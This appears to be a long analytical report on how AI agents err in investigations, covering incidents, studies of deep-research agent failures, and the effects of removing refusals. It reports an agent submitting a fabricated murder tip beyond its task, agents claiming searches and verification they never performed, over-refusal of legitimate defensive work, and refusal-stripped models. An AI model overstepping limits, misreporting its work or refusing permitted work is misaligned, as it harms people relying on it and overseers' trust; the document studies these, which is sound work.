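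How much blame the employee deserves depends on what the advice was, which Futurism does not report. If anyone with the right training could have seen the mistake at a glance, the company has a point. If the advice was plausible and only a test on a separate system would have revealed the problem, the employee's error was much more ordinary. Futurism also leaves out who noticed the exposure and how it ended. The assurance that "no user data was mishandled" comes from Meta itself.

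### An invented murder tip

On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 entered made-up information in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects information about unsolved killings. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model's task was to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, citing the BBC, reports that the model claimed to have seen someone matching the description in one of the cases.

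This agent produced a sample of what a visitor to the site might write. Unlike the chatbot that examined the manifest, it had not been asked to establish anything about the case. On the form, however, the text looked like a witness statement. The people at Anthropic who set up the test knew that the text was artificial, but the police could not tell that from the form.

Rzeczpospolita, drawing on Anthropic's report, also writes that the agent's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, making purchases and doing anything that could cause harm, but did not prohibit submitting forms. A false tip in a murder case could well cause harm, so the rule against harm arguably covered it. But the agent could follow that rule only if it recognised the harm, whereas a ban on submitting forms would not have depended on that judgement.

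A spam filter stopped the tip. The police found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to investigators. Spam filters generally look for signs of automated or unwanted messages and cannot check whether a witness saw anyone. The filter could also have stopped a true tip with the same features, or let through a false one that looked more natural.

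FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that the police department's regular process requires a person to review every tip, which provides a second safeguard after the filter. This tip apparently never reached a reviewer, since the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. The incident therefore does not show how well the reviewers would have done.

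Anthropic took much longer than the filter to detect the submission. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the company discovered it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and informed the department on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* says the discovery took two weeks, which contradicts the dates in the same article.

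A full transcript of the run would have included the submission from the first day, but finding it required a person or program to look through records of tests that had apparently finished normally. Anthropic has since ended the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. The news accounts do not explain what led the company to the tip in September, why the filter flagged it, or exactly what the agent wrote.

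### The errors missing from case reports

The single well-documented case of the ship is enough to show that a chatbot's mistake can pass through an official format and set a military operation in motion. False findings can also reach attackers, as well as organisations defending themselves. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an agent working for an intruder had overstated what it found, so the attackers had to check its claims.

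However, such cases, like the errors caught in the OpenAI investigation, cannot show how often AI findings are wrong. Suppose one organisation receives 20 false AI findings in a year and catches half of them, while another receives 500 and catches 2%. Each could report ten incidents. Judged by those incidents alone, the two would seem equally reliable, although the first missed 10 errors and the second missed 490.

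The errors that come to light are also unrepresentative. Acting on the claim about the ship required a dangerous and expensive operation, so officials had a strong reason to recheck it. If the chatbot had instead described real weapons components as ordinary machine parts, no planes would have taken off and probably nobody would have reopened the report. In the log case, too, a wrong statement that the intruder took no data leads the company to do nothing, which leaves no event to investigate.

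Some errors surface after people have acted on them, because the person harmed has reason to object. Rzeczpospolita cites an American Civil Liberties Union count of at least 15 wrongful arrests in the United States after faulty face recognition. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in custody because an algorithm had linked her to crimes in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Face recognition is a different technology from the agents and chatbots in the three incidents, but these cases still show how a false accusation differs from false reassurance. A customer whose data an intruder has copied may never learn that a report denied it, and so may never object.

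Collections of cases have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database's *United States military* page lists only one report for the ship incident and dates the incident September 18, when CNN published its story, although the events took place in the spring. The many articles about it add little independent confirmation because they largely repeat CNN. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred before in the intelligence community, but without a number this is little help in estimating a rate.

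It can also be hard to tell whether a disaster belongs in such a collection. The same page lists a US strike in February 2026 that reportedly killed at least 150 civilians at a primary school in Minab, Iran. The campaign used a targeting system that reportedly included Claude. According to the entry, though, outdated target data may have led the military to mistake the school for a military site. In that case the original error may have been in the data, and a reviewer would ask whether any person or system had checked how old it was.

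To estimate how often AI findings are false, someone has to choose a set of them before knowing which are wrong, and then check every one, including those that caused no trouble.

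## Where research agents go wrong, step by step

Studies of deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report or an answer, make this kind of count possible. Researchers can give the agents a fixed set of questions, keep every report or transcript, and look for errors in all of them, including errors that would never have caused trouble. Five teams did this in studies from 2025 and 2026. Two worked mainly from finished reports and three from transcripts.

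### Errors in finished reports

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) evaluated agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity alongside open-source ones. Its benchmark, FINDER, has 100 research assignments, which seven experts wrote by expanding the short questions in an older benchmark, DeepResearch Bench. Experts also wrote 419 checklist items on what the reports should contain.

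The team built a list of failure types from about 1,000 reports. Five AI models from different developers first described what had gone wrong, and the team merged their descriptions into 51 concepts. Three human experts then labelled samples of up to 54 runs, discussed their disagreements and settled on 14 types. They tracked their agreement with a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

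*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The team later coded 36 runs from two agents it had left out and needed no new types.

The 14 types of failure fall into three groups: reasoning, retrieval, and generation (writing the report). Generation accounted for over 39% of the failures and retrieval for over 32%, which leaves less than 29% for reasoning. The team singles out one type of generation failure, in which an agent fills a gap with professional-looking content that it has no evidence for. Agents understood their assignments fairly well, but they had more trouble gathering and checking evidence, and they often wrote as if they had evidence that they lacked.

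The team gave each agent a score of 100 × cos(*E*/100 × 90°) for each kind of failure, where *E* is the number of failures of that kind over the 100 assignments. This formula makes a moderately bad result look good. The Kimi K2 agent scored 93.5 for reasoning, 82.7 for retrieval and 20.3 for generation. By the formula, these scores correspond to 23, 38 and 87 failures.

The results also show that a manager who checks a report only for its required parts learns little about its evidence. Given English prompts, the agent MiroFlow satisfied 72% of the checklist items, more than any other system, but only 23% of its citations supported the claims they were attached to.

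### Whether the cited page exists

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist or because the page doesn't say what the report claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) covers only whether pages exist, which is much easier to test because a program can try to open each address without understanding the claim.

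When an address did not work, the program looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and the link had gone dead. Otherwise, the researchers counted the address as fabricated. This step needed no human labelling, so agreement between labellers is hardly an issue, but the result depends on how complete the archive is.

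Ten models and agents answered DeepResearch Bench questions. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were fabricated by this definition, and between 5% and 18% did not work for one reason or the other. (The abstract gives 53,090 addresses for this part of the study, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.) In a second test, three models with web search answered questions from 32 academic and professional fields. About 8% of their 168,021 addresses did not work. The rate varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4% in mathematics to 17% in healthcare and medicine.

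Rao and colleagues report that the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for the eight models that searched in a simpler way. Nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which had the highest rate of any system at 13.3%. OpenAI's deep research agent fabricated only 3.5%, less than most of the simpler models. With just two agents that differ this much, the pooled figure mostly reflects Gemini's rate and is weak evidence that longer research causes more fabrication.

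The true fabrication rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones, so the researchers are too confident in calling their figures lower bounds. A real page that the archive never saved counts as fabricated once it disappears, which raises the measured rate. An invented address can also happen to lead to a working page, for example if a website redirects unknown addresses to its home page, which lowers the measured rate.

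To reduce the errors, the team gave three models a program called urlhealth, which tests a link and looks it up in the archive. While answering 435 questions, the models could check their links and replace the bad ones. The share of links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures leave out the 10 to 20% of links that the program could not classify, often because a site blocked it. When the team opened a sample of 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for all the unclassified links, it adds about one or two percentage points of dead links. The method also depends on the model acting on what the tool returns. In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers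 were still bad.

A perfect result would mean only that every link opens. A model that has to replace a dead link can pass the program's check with any live page, including one unrelated to the claim. The same agent can have many working links but far fewer citations that support its claims. In the address study, about 81% of the links from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research worked. In the FINDER evaluation, which used longer versions of the same questions, 57% of its citations supported their claims. A dead link is a useful warning, but a reviewer still has to trace the source when the link works.

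### Marking the passage where the error enters

Reviewers can see from a finished report that a claim is unsupported, but rarely how the agent came to make it. Wang, Feng and colleagues therefore marked errors inside transcripts in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). They gave 465 questions to three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), each running in two agent programs, which produced 2,790 transcripts. They divided each transcript into passages with a single purpose, such as one search or one comparison of candidates.

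Two AI models from different developers flagged passages that might contain errors. Two human experts from a pool of seven then read the whole transcript, accepted or rejected each flag, and added errors the models had missed. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on the work. The paper does not report how often the experts agreed with each other or with the models.

The experts marked a passage as an error only if the agent committed to something mistaken or unsupported, or relied on such a commitment, and this affected the route to the answer. They did not count a failed search or a passing guess. By this standard, 67.7% of the transcripts contained an error. The figure was 97.3% for runs that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% for runs that ended in a right one.

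These percentages imply that about half of the runs reached the right answer, and that about 500 of those contained an error along the way. They also imply that about 96% of the runs with no marked error ended correctly, compared with about 27% of the runs with at least one. These last two figures are useful to a reviewer, who sees the transcript but does not yet know whether the answer is right.

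That is a large difference, but real reviewers should not expect to do as well. The experts could see the correct answer beside the transcript, while a reviewer of the log case has no answer key. The fatal step is much easier to spot when the reviewer already knows that the run failed.

Search passages were the most common, but only 2.9% of them contained an error, compared with 60.5% of passages in which the agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer and 51.8% of passages that wrote the final answer. Part of this gap comes from how errors were defined, since a search doesn't commit the agent to any conclusion and a final answer that repeats an earlier mistake counts as another error. Even so, a reviewer with limited time for a long transcript should probably spend most of it on the passages where the agent decides what to conclude.

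In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of conditions, including the year in which the *loser* turned professional. In its first passage, it settled on the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, without testing all the conditions. Later it found that Zhao had turned professional in 2016 and treated the condition as met, although Zhao had won. That contradiction is easy to see, but the mistake behind it came six passages earlier. By the time the contradiction appeared, every search was about the wrong match, so correcting the confusion between winner and loser would not have fixed the answer.

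### A check that left no trace

Another of the paper's examples has a correct answer, which makes it more awkward for reviewers. The question asks for the title of an essay written in 2008 by a doctoral student in history, about a 19th-century conflict. It gives three more clues:

- The acknowledgments thank an academic who took their first degree and their doctorate on different continents.
- The essay's author later completed a PhD at the university where they had been an undergraduate.
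- The author gave seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019 combined.

The main agent began sensibly. It picked out the seven talks as the most distinctive clue and told a helper agent to search historians' CVs, university pages and event announcements.

The helper replied that it had searched comprehensively and that the historian Alexis Peri matched, with seven talks. But the transcript contains no searches, page visits or other tool calls by the helper. Several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege, so the count of seven was doubtful even on its own evidence. The experts marked this reply as the first error.

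The main agent then adopted the claim. It also stated that Peri's education, the essay, its acknowledgments and the education of the academic thanked in them had all been confirmed. The experts marked this as a second error, because the main agent had presented a promising candidate as verified without checking it. The final report repeated that every condition had been independently checked, which was the third error, and gave the correct title, *Heroes, Cowards, & Traitors: The Crimean War & its Challenge to Russian Autocracy*.

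The transcript may be incomplete. Wang, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that real logs sometimes lack records, so the helper could have run searches that nobody saved. This makes little difference to a reviewer, because the claim about the seven talks is unsupported whether the helper invented the check or the record of it is missing.

A reviewer tracing sources can easily stop too soon here. Following "seven talks" back from the final report leads to the main agent's notes, and then to the helper's message, which says the same thing. The claim looks well confirmed because it appears in three places, but all three go back to one sentence. The reviewer has to go back one more step, and look for the searches behind the helper's message, to discover that no searches support it. Several of the AI models that the researchers tried as auditors found no error in this run, apparently because the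 answer was right.

A lucky guess about an essay title is harmless, but the same kind of assurance from a helper about the backup server in the log case would matter more if the main agent marked it "verified".

### Which agent introduced the error

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. One agent searches, others write notes on what the search found, and a coordinating agent turns the notes into a report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this process to a game of telephone. They traced unsupported sentences in finished reports back to the agent responsible in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

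Their method tests one sentence at a time against the material its author had received. GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, first looks for passages in that material that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the sentence is a *hallucination*. If they do, the judge sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the remaining passages do not fully support the sentence, it relied on uncited material. Finally, the judge checks the sentence's own citations, which may be missing or may not cover the whole sentence.

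"Hallucination" here means something the agent added that it had not been given, whether or not it is true. In one example, part of a sentence marked as a hallucination did appear on the cited web page, but the agent had never received that part of the page. The model had probably learned it in training.

To test the judge, two annotators labelled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third decided where they disagreed. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The judge gave the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences, a kappa of 0.62. That is respectable for a choice among six labels, but about one label in four was still different.

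The main results come from only 20 questions, with roughly 200 sentences sampled for most types of agent. In AI-Q, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's errors were distributed as follows.

| Part of AI-Q | Model | Faulty share of its own sampled output | Share of the final report's errors traced to it |
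|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Note-writing agent | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Search tool's summary of several pages | Commercial search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Search tool's extracts from single pages | Commercial search service | 3.8% | None |

The coordinating agent made mistakes less than half as often as the note-writing agent, yet the study attributes most of the report's errors to it. One reason is that the coordinating agent writes the report, so all of its mistakes reach the reader, while many faulty notes are never used. Another is that the study traces each error backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent that fails the test. Suppose a note contains an invented figure, and the coordinating agent copies the figure but drops the citation. The error is then attributed only to the coordinating agent, and the invention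 is not recorded. The 84.7% is therefore a fair measure of how often the coordinating agent made the last mistake, but it may overstate how often the errors began with that agent.

About 70% of the coordinating agent's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model throughout, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its reports, and many were precise statistics attached to a source that did not contain them. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the strength of the model matters more than how a system divides the work, but they acknowledge that they did not test this by changing the models while keeping the system fixed.

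The study's examples show how a made-up claim gets harder to detect as agents pass it along. In one, the search tool summarised some articles about a new US Space Force office and added a commitment to share tracking data, which none of the articles mentioned. The note-writing agent repeated the commitment and attached the articles' addresses. The coordinating agent summarised the note accurately and kept the citations, so the final claim cited three real articles that did not support it.

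In another case, the note-writing agent made up a set of commands for a Google cloud service and cited the official manual. The coordinating agent then reduced them to a general remark that the service allows scheduled limits. A technician who tried the original commands would have discovered the problem within a minute, but the general remark gives a reader nothing to try. When a claim in a report is oddly general, looking for the more specific claim it came from can help.

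### Summaries, and answers that change by themselves

These chains suggest that passing information through summaries does damage, but they do not prove it, because the agents at each stage also differ in other ways. A fairer test would have one model make each decision twice, once from the full text and once from a summary, and count how often the two decisions differed.

However, models can give different answers to the same input, so the test would also need a rerun on the full text for comparison. If 10% of decisions changed on the rerun, a 12% difference between the summary and the full text could be nearly all ordinary variation, while a 40% difference would clearly show that the summary matters.

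The same caution applies to attempts to repair an agent. Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the original pages. The other added a sentence to the coordinating agent's instructions telling it not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of properly supported sentences from 64.5% to just under 70% without lowering the reports' general quality.

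The paper calls this a substantial gain, but each figure has a standard error of between 3 and 4 points. If the figures are treated as independent measurements, the gain could be due to chance. Because all versions answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could be more sensitive, but the paper does not give one. The original system's figure rose from 58.7% on the first 20 questions to 64.5% on all 50, a larger increase than either repair achieved. The improvement is plausible, and both changes take few resources, so they may be worth adopting anyway.

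The added instruction to cite everything reduced sentences with no citation from 48% to 13% of the coordinating agent's errors, as intended. But citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other kinds, such as citations that cover only half a sentence, made up a larger share than before. An agent can follow such an instruction by adding citations that do not fully support its claims.

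A reviewer can use reruns too. If the agent in the log case reports in one run that the intruder took no data and in another, from the same logs, that the question is open, the evidence probably does not settle the matter. Two identical answers are less informative, because an agent that misreads the server's time zone once will probably misread it again.

### Stopping too early and losing the question

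Most of the errors described so far are in something the agent wrote. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, also looked for work that agents failed to do. They ran GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B on 403 questions with short factual answers, and had two research agents write 100 reports each. GPT-5 judged the transcripts, using categories the researchers had drawn up after reading a sample themselves. The paper reports no check of GPT-5's labels against human ones.

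On the factual questions the two models failed in different ways. GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence in 174 of its 403 runs, or 43%. MiroThinker-30B did so in 18. It kept searching but often searched badly, with vague queries or the same query again and again. (Its labels add up to 106 on one set of 100 questions and 96 on another, so its figures are approximate.)

An agent that stopped early could still answer correctly. On one set of 100 questions, the judge found that GPT-5-mini had stopped too soon in 75 runs and had made no error in only 19, yet 41 of its answers were right. At least 22 correct answers therefore came from runs that the judge had faulted and, like the claim about the seven talks, were poorly supported by the evidence.

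Yu and colleagues take the fact that models with more error-free runs also gave more right answers as confirmation that their categories are sound. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge's instructions included the correct answer and defined success as having found the information that matched it. A judge following those instructions will tend to call a run error-free when its answer is right.

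The two research agents also had contrasting faults. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, drifted away from what the user had asked in 51 of its 100 reports and made claims without evidence in 25. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7 and made claims without evidence in 80. The agents differed in both the model and the surrounding program, so we can't tell which was responsible. The most useful check for a reviewer is therefore to compare an Open Deep Research report with the original question and a Step Deep Research report with its sources.

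The study also recorded clumsy or failed tool calls, such as typing a web address into a search engine instead of opening the page, but these are a poor guide to whether an agent's conclusion is wrong. MiroThinker-30B made these errors in 72% of its steps on one benchmark, GAIA, and still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, which has harder questions, it made them in only 25% of its steps but answered just 17% correctly. By the simple formula for chains of steps, it would have had almost no chance of success on GAIA, but agents recover from most of these errors.

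### How far the numbers can be trusted

The five studies broadly agree that agents go wrong less often in searching than in deciding what the results mean and writing them up. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five used questions from DeepResearch Bench or, in the case of FINDER, longer versions of them. The methods also favour this result, either by not counting failed searches as errors or by starting at the end when tracing what went wrong. The main exception is GPT-5-mini's tendency to stop early, which most of the other methods would have trouble detecting because they examine what an agent wrote.

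AI models did much of the judging, and some judged output from the same model. GPT-5 assessed reports that GPT-5 had written. GPT-5 mini assessed MS-Agent, whose note-writing and drafting agents run on GPT-5 mini, and humans checked GPT-5 mini's labels only for AI-Q. As in the Hugging Face investigation, a judge may overlook mistakes it would have made itself. The labels that experts confirmed in Wang, Feng and colleagues' transcripts deserve the most trust, although AI models chose which passages the experts looked at first.

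The five teams examined research by models released before the middle of 2026, some of them much earlier. Newer models may well make fewer errors. If the contrast between AI-Q and TrajectoryKit also holds for newer models, the remaining errors will include fewer invented statistics and more citations of real sources that do not quite support the sentence. Such citations take longer to check than invented statistics. None of the studies compared a model with a version that refuses less, so they are not evidence that a minimally filtered model would do better or worse.

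The tasks also differ from an investigation because they rely mostly on public web pages and many have a known answer. An agent reading a company's logs works with records nobody has written about, so it can't find the answer summarised on another page. Error rates from one setting should not be applied to the other, though errors probably arise in similar ways in both.

Finally, all of these counts treat errors as equal. In AI-Q's reports, about 41% of the sentences that needed support from a citation lacked it, but fewer than a third of the errors the team traced were hallucinations. By a rough calculation, an agent had added something without evidence in about 13% of the sentences, and in most of the other unsupported sentences the fault was in the citation. A report whose only fault was the sentence "The intruder took no customer data" would score far better on such a count than a log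 report with ten correct login times and no references.

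## Does removing refusals change a model's accuracy?

Some researchers have compared models with versions of themselves that refuse less, mostly on short exam questions, but apparently no published study has compared them on a long investigation. The answer also depends on how the minimally filtered model was obtained, because two of the four methods leave the model itself unchanged.

### Switching off the filter

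Switching off a provider's filter should not change the answer to a request the filter would have passed, because the same model receives the same request. With the filter off, the model also receives the requests the filter would have blocked.

A test that Anthropic published in October 2026 shows how much filter settings can affect a model's performance. The company ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in planning and carrying out multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each challenge under each filter setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

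| Filter setting | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The completion rate rose from 0 to 8 to 68% without any change in the model. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, about the same as under Red Team Access.

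The benchmark tests attacks, and Anthropic designed Defense Access for defensive work, so the 46 blocked trials are not evidence that the tier fails defenders. The benchmark also measures whether the model completed an operation, and a model can be good at that and still write inaccurate reports.

In a long investigation, one block can affect many later steps. If the filter stops an agent from reading a malicious script in step 40, the agent has to choose step 41 without knowing what the script did. It would still answer any given request as well as before, but its later requests are different from those it would have made after reading the script.

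An open-weight model run as published is also unaltered, though it may be weaker than the hosted model it replaces. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia considers the leading commercial models usually the best available, but advises forensic investigators to use both hosted and local models, depending on the job. She teaches a course on running models locally, so she has some stake in the advice.

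### Helpful-only versions

A fair test of a helpful-only model's accuracy would compare it with the released version on the same tasks, using only tasks that neither refuses. But developers tend to need helpful-only versions for tasks the released version would refuse, such as Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns. If the released version keeps refusing, there is no score to compare with the helpful-only model's.

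The closest evidence comes from *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), an experiment on the refusals used in safety training. Some models learned only from explanations of why a request was a problem, without a statement of refusal. Changes like this barely affected scores on general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. But the experiment changed how models learned to decline harmful requests, and a helpful-only model doesn't learn to decline them at all. The result is mildly reassuring about helpful-only models, but it doesn't measure their accuracy.

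### A test with nothing to refuse

Models with refusals removed are easy to get. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers label them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days.

Fafuła's study of altered models, a draft from July 2026, looked for side effects of removing refusals on a task that gave the models no reason to refuse. It used two models, Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, each in its original form and in a version from which the same outside publisher had removed refusals. Each version played the research director of an investment fund and had to bet on whether a share would rise or fall over the coming week, rate its confidence, and write a sentence admitting the weak point of its decision.

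The bets covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. For each company and week, every version read the same analysts' briefs and the same debate, and bet five times. That made 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in all. The two original models made 10,800 of these decisions and never refused, so removing refusals should have changed nothing.

Fafuła *preregistered* three predictions, which means recording them before collecting the data so that nobody can fit them to the results. Only one counts as confirmed.

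| Effect of removing refusals | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bets that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered and confirmed |
| Share of confidence ratings at or below 0.45 | No change | −0.15 points | Preregistered as a fall, not confirmed |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | From 3.68 to 2.73 | From 3.46 to 1.29 | Exploratory, because Fafuła fixed the word list only after the run |
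| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |
| Average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |

In weeks when the market fell, the altered Gemma still bet on a rise 9.0 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 10.3 points more often. The original and altered versions had the same evidence, so a rising market alone does not explain the extra optimism.

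Stated confidence fell very slightly in the altered Gemma and rose in the other altered model. Both altered models used fewer words such as "risk" and "doubt" and more such as "although" and "but". All four versions were about equally consistent, changing their bet in only 5 to 9% of cases when they repeated the same decision.

The study measured decisions and tone, not factual accuracy in investigations. Fafuła chose weekly share prices because predicting them is close to a coin flip. None of the four versions showed any skill at it, so the test could not reveal a loss of accuracy. Nobody has tested whether a model that is more optimistic about shares would also be readier to conclude that an intruder took no data. The results do give a reviewer reason not to judge an altered model's evidence by how hesitant the model sounds, because the alteration can change the tone while the evidence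 stays the same.

The study also shows how easily an apparent side effect of removing refusals can have another cause. In a pilot, Fafuła compared models compressed by different programs, and the altered model appeared to have lost its low-confidence answers. With uncompressed models, the altered Gemma gave more answers at the lower end of the scale. The altered Gemma later turned out to come with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded and repeated that run. Someone who downloads an altered model for an investigation could run into the same fault and attribute its effects to the removal of refusals.

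All the altered models came from one publisher, and the study used a single task, in Polish. Another publisher's alterations might have different side effects.

### Test scores before and after

Ordinary exams can show whether removing refusals has damaged a model's knowledge. The usual one is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), six models answered 1,000 MMLU questions before and after refusal removal. Four scored slightly higher afterwards and two slightly lower. The largest change was a drop from 74.7% to 72.6%. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even that drop could be due to chance.

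Other results are similar, with some exceptions. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), the MMLU scores of four small models fell by 0 to 3.6 points. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that removing refusals from a model tuned for military use caused an average relative drop of 2% in its results on other military tasks.

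An average can hide serious damage to one skill, though. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) gives scores for three versions of each of several small models after abliteration, a common name for refusal removal. One version of Yi-1.5-9B scored 52.1% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, down from the original model's 70.9%, while the other two scored 72.4% and 70.5%. The damaged version lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, which tests knowledge. Somebody who checked only that score would have missed the problem and might have trusted the model to add up how much data had left a server.

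More recent models show the same pattern of mostly small changes and a few large losses. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that 42 altered models' average scores on five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, but two further versions lost about 8 and 21 points. Investigators can therefore tell little about a refusal-removed model's accuracy from its label, and the version they plan to use needs its own tests, including some on calculation if the work involves any.

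None of these scores measures truthfulness, and the tests consist of short questions. Small losses could matter more in a long chain of steps. If each step succeeds independently 98% of the time, an agent has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. At 97%, that number falls to about 23. An exam score does not measure reliability per step, so this calculation is only a reason not to dismiss a one-point loss.

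The way a benchmark scores refusals can also make a model look more or less accurate than it is. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, does not count refusals as errors in its hallucination score. For example, a model might refuse 20 of 100 questions and get 8 of the other 80 wrong, while its altered version answers all 100 and gets 10 wrong. Both are wrong in 10% of the answers they give. Under the *SSP-Bench* rule, the original scores 92% and the altered version 90%, so removing refusals seems to reduce accuracy. If refusals count as failures, the scores are 72% and 90%, so removing them seems to improve accuracy greatly.

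### What refusals leave out

The alternative to a minimally filtered model is usually one that declines part of the work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused or answered evasively 12.2% of the time, and the rate varied widely by task.

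| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses in a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | None |

Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, refused 6.6% of the requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

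Campbell and colleagues attribute the zero refusal rate for log analysis to the lack of attack vocabulary in those requests. Models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. The zero may therefore not apply to logs of real break-ins, which are full of such language, as Hugging Face's responders found.

Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. Students who said so were refused more often (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. Students may also have mentioned authorisation mainly when a request was delicate. The team checked this by rephrasing refused requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if the team retried only refused requests, as its description suggests, some might have succeeded on a second attempt even without rewording.

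A student who gets a refusal can see it and try again. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may instead fail and report the task as complete. They did not test agents, but the warning is plausible because coding agents have often skipped files without saying so.

Refusals have left similar gaps outside computer security. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used models to label themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests. They often declined passages about race or sexual activity, topics central to the original study. The passages they did read supported the themes they found well, so checking the finished work against those passages would have revealed few problems.

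There is less evidence from military questions. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark on military rules, the model that refused most often declined only 9 questions, or 1.7%. The paper reports that refusals tended to involve grave matters such as the treatment of detainees, but there were too few to be strong evidence of a pattern. FitzGerald and colleagues used harder questions. Removing refusals raised their model's answer rate by 66.5 percentage points, so the original model must have left at least that share of the questions unanswered.

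The overall share of refusals can mislead. In an invented example, an agent investigates a break-in using a log of 10,000 entries, 400 of which record the break-in. The provider's filter blocks 500 entries, or 5% of the log. Of those, 360 record the break-in and 140 are harmless entries that look suspicious. The agent therefore reads 95% of the log but only 40 of the 400 entries about the break-in. If those 40 show the intruder logging in and listing some folders, the agent may report that the intruder took no customer data, and every detail in its report could match the entries it read. If 500 entries had been blocked at random, the agent would have lost only about 20 of the 400.

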